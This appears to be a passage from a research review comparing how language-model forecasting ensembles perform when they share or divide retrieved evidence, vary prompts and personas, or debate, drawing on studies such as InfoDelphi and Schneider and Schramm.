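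Agreement between different models is also weak evidence when they have read the same search results. In Tao and colleagues' study, the four models' forecasts moved closer together in the last days before an event, but the average forecast hardly became more accurate.

### When retrieval makes forecasts worse

Genuine news can make a model's forecasts less accurate. Lu and Zhang tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B, on 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench. Each model made forecasts with and without news articles. The articles came from a collection of 17.4 million, and all had been online before the forecast date.

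| Forecaster | Brier score | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen without articles | 0.159 | 33% |
| Qwen with articles | 0.250 | 49% |
| Hermes without articles | 0.192 | 42% |
| Hermes with articles | 0.226 | 48% |
| Always answering 15% | 0.127 | 15% |

Only 15% of the events happened, but Qwen's average forecast was 18 points higher than that without articles and 34 points higher with them. The square of that average error rose from 0.032 to 0.116, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the increase in Qwen's Brier score. Averaging forecasts does not remove a shared bias like this. The articles did contain useful information, since both models became slightly better at ranking events that happened above events that didn't.

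The mean forecast rose with the number of retrieved articles, from 20% with none to 46% with three to five. Some of that rise may have occurred because more likely events get more coverage. But differences between questions can't explain the increases in the table, which compares the same questions with and without articles. One plausible reason for those increases is that newspapers report that a company is considering a listing but seldom report that it still hasn't filed.

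Repeating the forecasts would not have revealed the problem. When Lu and Zhang ran the Qwen system twice with different random seeds, its forecasts changed by only 6 points on average.

They also had Qwen make one forecast from each article, plus one with no article, and took the median. This improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, which they attribute to removing the optimism that came from seeing many articles together. The new score was still worse than the score from using no articles. The method also prevents any single forecast from combining a deadline from one article with a company's timetable from another.

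Small models may not be representative of leading ones. Search results improved the forecasts of all four models that Tao and colleagues tested, and the improvement was significant for two. GPT-5.6 Terra's Brier score, for example, fell from 0.260 without search results to 0.217 with them. Planted articles can mislead systems that forecast from the news.

### Agents that search separately

If each agent does its own research, one agent's poor search query need not affect the others. Alur and colleagues designed the AIA Forecaster this way, with ten agents and a supervisor.

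Letting agents choose their searches as they go improved accuracy on ForecastBench. With the better of two search services, the Brier score was 0.1140, compared with 0.1174 when the system ran three queries written in advance and 0.1230 with no search. The gain was similar with the other service. In *FutureSim* (2026), GPT-5.5 did much worse than a simple reference forecast when it could make only one query.

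These results favour searching in several steps, but one agent could do that and pass its findings to ten forecasters. To isolate the benefit of separate searches, researchers would have to compare forecasts from ten agents that each run their own search against ten forecasts based on one agent's search results. Alur and colleagues compare search methods, and they compare one forecast with ten, but neither comparison isolates this benefit.

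In that second comparison, a single forecast scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. The earlier formula for a group's expected squared error gives about 0.1135 for the mean of an unlimited number of such agents, so the agents shared about 96% of their squared error even though they searched separately. Much of this shared error must come from the unpredictability of the events, so it doesn't show that the agents found the same articles.

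The supervisor's searches seem to improve its forecasts. A supervisor that could run new searches lowered the score to 0.1125, while one that only read the ten agents' reasoning and combined their forecasts scored 0.1168, worse than the simple mean. Alur and colleagues found that models asked to combine forecasts tend to give outliers too much weight. The searching supervisor replaced the mean only when it was highly confident in its change. Because it looks for disagreements among the agents, it would have little reason to search for an article that all ten had missed.

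### The prompt as a briefing

A prompt can shift every forecast even if it contains no facts about the event. In one version of the Qwen system, Lu and Zhang told the model that most questions of this kind resolve No and that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. The mean forecast fell from 49% to 39%, and the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184. But this version also filtered articles more strictly and kept at most five, so the wording may account for only part of the change.

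The stated base rate suited these questions, but it could make a whole ensemble worse on questions that mostly resolve Yes, as could the status-quo reminder that Metaculus gave its bots.

Finding a prompt wording that reliably improves forecasts has proved difficult. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared a plain prompt with more than 30 others, including some that asked for self-critique or offered a tip. Only two made a statistically significant difference, and both made forecasts less accurate. A prompt that called for Bayesian reasoning raised the Brier score by 0.03. Asking the model to start from a base rate lowered it by 0.011, but that change was not statistically significant.

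Another approach is to give each copy of a model a different persona, a description of the expert it should imitate. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) gave GPT-4o 2,368 economic personas and had each one answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. In each round, every persona received the same central bank press release and recent data.

Adding personas to the prompts made almost no difference to the accuracy of the median forecasts, whose error differed by 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31). The personas' forecasts of the following year's growth had a typical standard deviation of 0.05 points, compared with 0.26 for the human panel. Both panels' median forecasts were off by about 0.5 points. By the ambiguity decomposition, averaging could therefore remove only about 1% of a typical persona's squared error, compared with roughly a fifth of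 a typical human forecaster's.

Personas can have larger effects on other tasks. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that they considerably widened the range of opinions from seven models, although about 60 extra words of demographic detail had almost no further effect. That study measured diversity, not accuracy. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) found lower errors in labour-market forecasts with some personas and combinations of personas. Perhaps personas matter less when the prompt contains recent figures that suggest an obvious answer.

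### Variation that adds information

Varying the prompts helps an ensemble's average if it reduces the errors that the forecasts share. If it only makes each forecast more erratic, it lowers the correlation between errors and makes the average slightly worse. Here is an invented example with ten forecasts:

| Prompts | Shared error variance | Individual error variance | Correlation | Error variance of the average |
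|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 9.1 |
| Varied at random | 9 | 5 | 0.64 | 9.5 |
| Directed at different evidence | 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 4.6 |

Random variation raises the effective number of forecasters from 1.1 to 1.5, but only because each forecast becomes less accurate. Prompts that send one agent to regulatory filings and another to the record of similar companies could reduce the shared error, because the agents would be less likely to miss the same fact.

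Some evidence for this distinction comes from checking mathematical proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared 12 prompts that looked for different kinds of flaw with 12 repetitions of the best single prompt. The varied prompts were more accurate, even though the repeated prompt had the advantage of a voting threshold chosen with hindsight. Merging all 12 prompts into one long prompt did about as well as the basic prompt. However, a proof can be checked for one kind of flaw at a time, and it's less clear how to divide up a forecast.

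The average product of two forecasts' errors, suggested earlier as a test for briefings, also works for prompts. In the example, random variation leaves this average at 9, and directing the prompts at different evidence lowers it to 4.

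## Experiments that give models the same evidence or split it

Giving each model different documents stops one misleading article from reaching every model, but it also hides useful articles from some of them, so the models usually discuss the question before making their final forecasts. Two experiments have compared this approach with giving every model the same documents, using real forecasting questions. One reports a clear advantage for dividing the evidence. In the other, discussion helped groups of different models by about the same amount whether the evidence was divided or identical.

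### How InfoDelphi divides the evidence

Li, Tao and colleagues describe a forecasting system called InfoDelphi in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*. They tested it on 250 resolved yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 231 from FutureX, a collection of forecasting questions. They gathered up to 20 documents per question beforehand, so every method worked from the same material. The main tests used three copies of one model, GPT-5.4 mini:

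1. Software ranks the documents by how well their words match the question, and the top half go to all three agents.
2. The software deals out the remaining documents in turn, so each agent gets some that the others don't have.
3. Each agent gives a probability and writes an argument that cites its documents.
4. Each agent reads the others' arguments and the full text of the documents they cited, then forecasts again. It doesn't see their probabilities, so it can't anchor on them.
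5. The system averages the three new forecasts and moves the result towards 30% to correct for overconfidence.

### A formula for the error correlation

Li and colleagues treat each agent's error as a weighted sum of an error from the common documents and an error from the agent's private ones. If c is the common share of the evidence, then

agent's error = c × common error + (1 − c) × private error

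They assume that the common error and all the private errors are independent of one another. Suppose the common error has variance V and each private error has variance W. The common term then has variance c²V and the private term (1 − c)²W. As in the earlier model of shared and independent errors, the correlation is the common term's fraction of the total variance:

correlation = c²V / (c²V + (1 − c)²W)

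If V and W are equal, the correlation is 0.5 when half of the evidence is common and 1 when all of it is.

The two variances probably differ, because the common half contains more documents than any agent's private portion, so more of its errors cancel. Li and colleagues also give a more detailed model in which each document contributes an independent error and an agent's error is the average over the documents it reads. If 12 of 24 documents are common to all agents and each agent has four private ones, each agent reads 16 documents, three-quarters of them common, and the correlation is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

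This more detailed model predicts that a panel with evidence divided as in the experiment will do worse, before any discussion, than one whose agents all read everything. If each document's error has variance 1, the average of the divided panel's three forecasts has an error variance of 1/16 × (0.75 + 0.25/3), or about 0.052. Li and colleagues point out that this is 17% lower than if all three agents had read the same 16 documents. But in their experiment, agents with identical evidence read all 24 documents, which would give an error variance of 1/24, or about 0.042. The divided panel's average gives each common document three times the weight of each private one, when equal weights would be best. The average of the ten analysts' reports overweighted the dealer survey for the same reason.

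The formula also implies that agents with identical evidence never disagree. In the experiment, their first forecasts differed about as much as those of agents with divided evidence, because copies of a model vary by chance. The formula leaves out this variation, which averaging can remove. It also leaves out errors from the agents' common training and the unpredictability of the events, which dividing documents can't remove.

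Li and colleagues extend their model to allow for common training by letting private errors correlate. If half of the evidence is common, the variances are equal and the private errors correlate at 0.6, the overall correlation is 0.8, compared with 0.5 if the private errors were uncorrelated.

Changing the common share to 30% or 70% did not significantly change InfoDelphi's accuracy, although the formula with equal variances gives correlations of 0.16 and 0.84 for those shares. Li and colleagues think the initial split matters little because the agents soon receive the documents that others cite.

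### What the scores show

The table gives Brier scores before the final correction for overconfidence.

| Evidence | What the agents exchanged | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | Arguments and cited documents | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| Identical | Arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Identical | Cited arguments only | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Divided | Probabilities only | 0.1687 | – |
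| Divided | Nothing | 0.1698 | – |
| Always forecasting the base rate | – | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |

Li and colleagues conclude that dividing the evidence matters most, because it was the only part of the system whose removal made the Polymarket score significantly worse, from 0.1647 to 0.1815. But in that test, the agents with identical evidence could also see one another's probabilities. When agents had identical evidence but couldn't see the probabilities, the score was 0.1649, almost the same as with divided evidence.

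On FutureX, withholding the probabilities hardly helped, and the divided panel was significantly better (0.2212 against 0.2426). The exchange of probabilities could therefore explain almost none of the advantage on FutureX, though it could explain nearly all of it on the other set of questions, and nothing in the experiment explains this difference.

All nine methods that Li and colleagues compared with InfoDelphi did worse on both question sets than always forecasting the base rate, the share of questions that resolved Yes (23.2% on Polymarket and 35.5% on FutureX). Nobody could have known the exact base rates in advance, but a method that uses news should still beat a constant forecast. The models tended to overestimate the probability that events would happen, so InfoDelphi may have done better partly by overestimating it less.

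The final correction provides a way to check this. It moves forecasts above 30% halfway towards 30%, and those below 30% a fifth of the way, so 70% becomes 50% and 10% becomes 14%. Li and colleagues chose these settings using the Polymarket questions, which may have improved InfoDelphi's corrected score of 0.1575 on those questions, though a cross-check suggested that any such advantage was small. They then applied the same settings to FutureX, and the score improved from 0.2212 to 0.2006.

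InfoDelphi's best rival was the panel that had identical evidence and exchanged probabilities. The reported improvements of 13% and 18% over that panel compare InfoDelphi's corrected forecasts with the panel's uncorrected ones. When neither is corrected, InfoDelphi's advantage is about 9% on both Polymarket and FutureX. When both are corrected, it is about 5% on Polymarket and 3% on FutureX, and neither difference is statistically significant.

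Overconfidence probably isn't the whole explanation, because the correction can't change how the forecasts are ranked, and InfoDelphi also ranked them better. On Polymarket, 75.7% of the time it gave an event that happened a higher probability than one that didn't, compared with 71.1% for the rival panel. On FutureX, the figures were 71.1% and 69.4%.

Disagreement among agents with identical evidence fell by about three-quarters after one round, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. The forecasts of agents with divided evidence stayed much further apart. Li and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the forecasts, but the benefit of averaging depends on the variance, which falls by a larger proportion. If the standard deviation on a question falls from 8 percentage points to 2, the benefit falls from 0.0064 to 0.0004.

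Losing disagreement doesn't necessarily make the average less accurate, as the Zurich experiment showed. It is unclear whether discussion harmed the panel with identical evidence, because the reported comparisons don't include its Brier score before the discussion. The agents in that panel also saw one another's probabilities, which may be why they converged.

### Two panels at work

One Polymarket question asked whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say "nervous" during an appearance on the television show *Saturday Night Live*. InfoDelphi's agents began with forecasts of 68%, 72% and 22%. The two high forecasts relied on an interview in which she had used the word. The third agent argued that any particular word was unlikely to come up in a short appearance. After the other two agents read this argument, their forecasts fell to 28% and 24%. Carpenter didn't say the word. A panel whose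 agents all had the same evidence had settled on 68%.

Li and colleagues credit the divided evidence for the correction. But two agents cited the interview in their first forecasts, and a private document goes to only one agent, so the interview must have been shared with all the agents, including the one that dissented. That agent's other documents may have led it to a different conclusion, or it may have disagreed by chance, as copies with identical evidence sometimes do.

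Dividing the evidence can't help when every document misleads in the same way. Another question asked whether Starbucks would say "comparable sales" on an earnings call. The company's documents used the phrase "comparable store sales", which didn't count. All three agents missed the distinction. They initially put the probability of yes at 94% or higher and stayed at 93% or higher after discussion, but the answer was no.

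### Why debate may not bring agents closer to the truth

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why debate among similar agents might not improve their accuracy. It models an agent's belief as a bag of balls, each standing for an answer.

Suppose three agents each have a bag with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so each assigns the right answer a 60% probability. Each agent draws a ball, announces the answer it represents and puts the ball back. Each agent then adds three balls to its own bag, one for each announced answer, including its own.

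| Right answers announced | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. Further rounds may move the agents towards the right answer or away from it, but their expected belief stays at 60%.

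Debate can still make the group's answer slightly worse, because it makes the agents more likely to be right or wrong together. In this example, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time before the debate and about 64.2% after one round. If the agents instead report their beliefs as probabilities and the event happens, their expected squared error rises from 0.16 to about 0.17.

The result requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it hears from. This is true if all the agents start with the same belief and hear everyone's answers. The agents must also learn only by counting answers and ignore the reasons for them. Identical documents make equal beliefs more likely, but the theorem doesn't require them.

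Choi and colleagues also consider agents with different beliefs. If every agent hears all the others and all the bags contain the same number of balls, the group's average belief is still expected to stay the same. Giving agents different documents therefore isn't enough to make debate useful. The agents also have to respond to something besides one another's answers, such as the arguments or the documents.

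Choi and colleagues compared debate with simple voting on seven tests with fixed answers, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine but not forecasting. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a vote on the agents' first answers was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 73.8% for a vote after two rounds of debate and an average of 72.1% for a single agent. Over five rounds of debate, the average agent's accuracy changed little on most tests but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic, so real debates can do worse than the theorem predicts.

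Other papers find that debate can help under different assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) finds that the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more often right. In the example above, if each right answer added 1.5 balls instead of one, the expected belief would rise from 60% to 63.5% after one round. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar result if agents' criticisms of one another's arguments tend to favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a proof by Hu and colleagues that, under certain conditions, debate can beat a majority vote on the first answers.

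Debate about forecasts may be less likely to meet such conditions than debate about mathematics, because an agent can check a step in a calculation but not whether a company will file for a stock listing by March. It can still check whether an argument misquotes a document or confuses two dates, and some of InfoDelphi's corrections were of this kind.

### Same or different models, shared or divided information

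Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, varied both the models and the information. They used 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. A mixed group had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a same-model group had three copies of one of these models.

For each question, a model condensed comments from the Metaculus website into three separate items. In the shared condition, every agent received all three items, and in the divided condition, each agent received a different one. Each agent first forecast alone, then saw the others' reasoning and probabilities and could revise its forecast. The group's forecast was the median of the three agents' forecasts.

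The table shows the groups' log loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The p-values are for the change in log loss.

| Models | Information | Log loss before discussion | Log loss after | p | Brier score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 | 0.153, 0.145 |
| Mixed | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.162, 0.153 |
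| Same | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 | 0.169, 0.170 |
| Same | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 | 0.171, 0.177 |

Discussion improved the average log loss only in the mixed groups, and the improvement was statistically significant only when they shared the information. Even that result is uncertain, because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The improvement was almost as large with shared information as with divided information, but it varied much less from question to question.

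Agents with one or three items of information were not significantly more accurate than agents with none, so the items may not have been useful enough to test the effect of dividing them. For a question about whether new US unemployment claims would exceed 220,000 in a certain week, one item gave a recent figure of 247,000, while another listed the states with the largest increases. An agent with only the list of states would have missed the most useful number, but items like that list gave the agents little useful information to share.

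Before discussion, the groups with divided information scored slightly better than those with shared information, although each agent saw only a third as much. Schneider and Schramm didn't test whether this difference was significant, but their other results suggest it could have arisen because taking the median helped more when information was divided. In the mixed groups, the average agent's log loss was about 0.542 with one item and 0.529 with all three. Taking the median reduced it by 0.067 with divided information, to 0.475, but by only 0.028 with shared information, to 0.501. In the same-model groups, the reductions were about 0.032 and 0.015.

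This is the pattern to expect if dividing the information makes each agent slightly less accurate but their errors less correlated. It is only weak evidence, because the differences are small and a few very confident mistakes can greatly affect log loss.

Other experiments support the finding that discussion helps different models more than copies of one model. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from different companies forecast 44 outcomes of the 2026 football World Cup, using identical prompts, no search tool and no recent news. The models discussed each question in a chat and agreed on a probability. The average of these agreed forecasts was more accurate than the average of the models' independent forecasts on 31 of the 44.

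Part of this gain may have come from increased confidence, since Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues scored forecasts of whether the market's favourite would win, and 35 of the 44 favourites did. The best of the three models was also more accurate alone than the discussion groups, although nobody could have known beforehand which model that would be. Groups of copies gained nothing from discussion when they estimated the number of disks in a jar or reviewed research papers, but the researchers didn't test copies on the World Cup forecasts.

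*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models on questions with known answers. When the first majority was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of the same model. But debate generally did no better than combining the same number of independent answers.

### Numbers, arguments and documents

These results are consistent with the idea that discussion helps when it gives an agent something it lacked and can recognise as new. Discussion between different models can help even when they have the same documents, because they may interpret them differently, although their errors are still strongly correlated (0.77 on average in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*). Discussion between copies of the same model can add much less when they have the same documents.

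An agent can tell whether another agent's probability reflects new evidence if it also sees which articles that agent cited, but not from the probability alone. Similarly, the two forecasts in the coin example didn't reveal whether the forecasters had seen the same flip.

*Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* extends the jury theorems to groups that talk before voting. Its model suggests that discussion helps when it stops voters from counting widespread evidence too many times, but does harm when it worsens this problem.

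InfoDelphi's Polymarket scores partly fit this explanation. When the agents had identical evidence, the panel that exchanged probabilities did much worse than the one that exchanged only cited arguments. When the evidence was divided, exchanging only probabilities did no harm compared with no discussion. These two results are not fully comparable because the agents with identical evidence exchanged arguments along with their probabilities. On FutureX, letting agents with identical evidence see one another's probabilities made almost no difference.

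The same explanation might account for Schneider and Schramm's finding that copies with divided information gained nothing from discussion. Those copies saw one another's probabilities, and the facts they could share were not very useful. InfoDelphi's copies exchanged whole documents but not probabilities. However, their gain from discussion on Polymarket was only about 0.005 and wasn't statistically significant, so the two experiments may not differ in the effect of discussion.

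Agents also have to mention their private evidence before anyone else can use it. *Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of language models have the same trouble with hidden profiles as human groups. InfoDelphi requires agents to cite the documents they rely on, but the others never see a document if its only reader considers it unimportant.

### The missing experiment

Neither experiment can show how much of a gain comes from the models, the evidence or the exchange of numbers, because neither varies all three separately. InfoDelphi's comparisons of divided and identical evidence used copies of one model, and Schneider and Schramm's agents always saw one another's probabilities. A fuller experiment would combine these conditions:

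| What varies | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Models | Copies of one model; different models |
| Evidence | All documents for everyone; the same two-thirds for everyone; two-thirds each, partly private |
| Exchange | Probabilities only; arguments and documents only; both |

Researchers need the condition in which everyone reads the same two-thirds of the documents to separate the effect of reading different documents from the effect of reading fewer. They can use the condition in which everyone reads everything to test whether an organiser who has all the documents should divide them. There would be six kinds of panel, and the researchers could reuse each panel's first forecasts for all three kinds of discussion.

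Researchers would record the average agent's squared error, the average product of two agents' errors and the correlation between errors before and after each discussion. The correlation alone could mislead because it would rise even if discussion only removed the agents' individual errors and left their shared errors unchanged. The average product would show whether the shared errors had changed. Schneider and Schramm did not report correlations between their agents' errors.

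The documents would have to improve the forecasts, which the researchers could check by including agents that receive no documents. The researchers would also need to correct each panel's overconfidence using a separate set of questions, so that a panel couldn't score better just by being more cautious.

The experiment would need many more questions than either study used. Suppose discussion improves the Brier score by 0.005, about as much as it did for InfoDelphi on Polymarket, and the effect varies between questions as much as it did in Schneider and Schramm's mixed groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the experiment would need about 800 questions with shared information and about 3,300 with divided information.

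Researchers could also plant a false figure in one document, like the typist's error in the carmaker's packet, and track how far it spreads. If the document is private, the figure can distort only one agent's first forecast. But if that agent cites the document, InfoDelphi sends the full text to the other two. Li and colleagues warn that a persuasive but flawed argument can spread through the panel in the same way.
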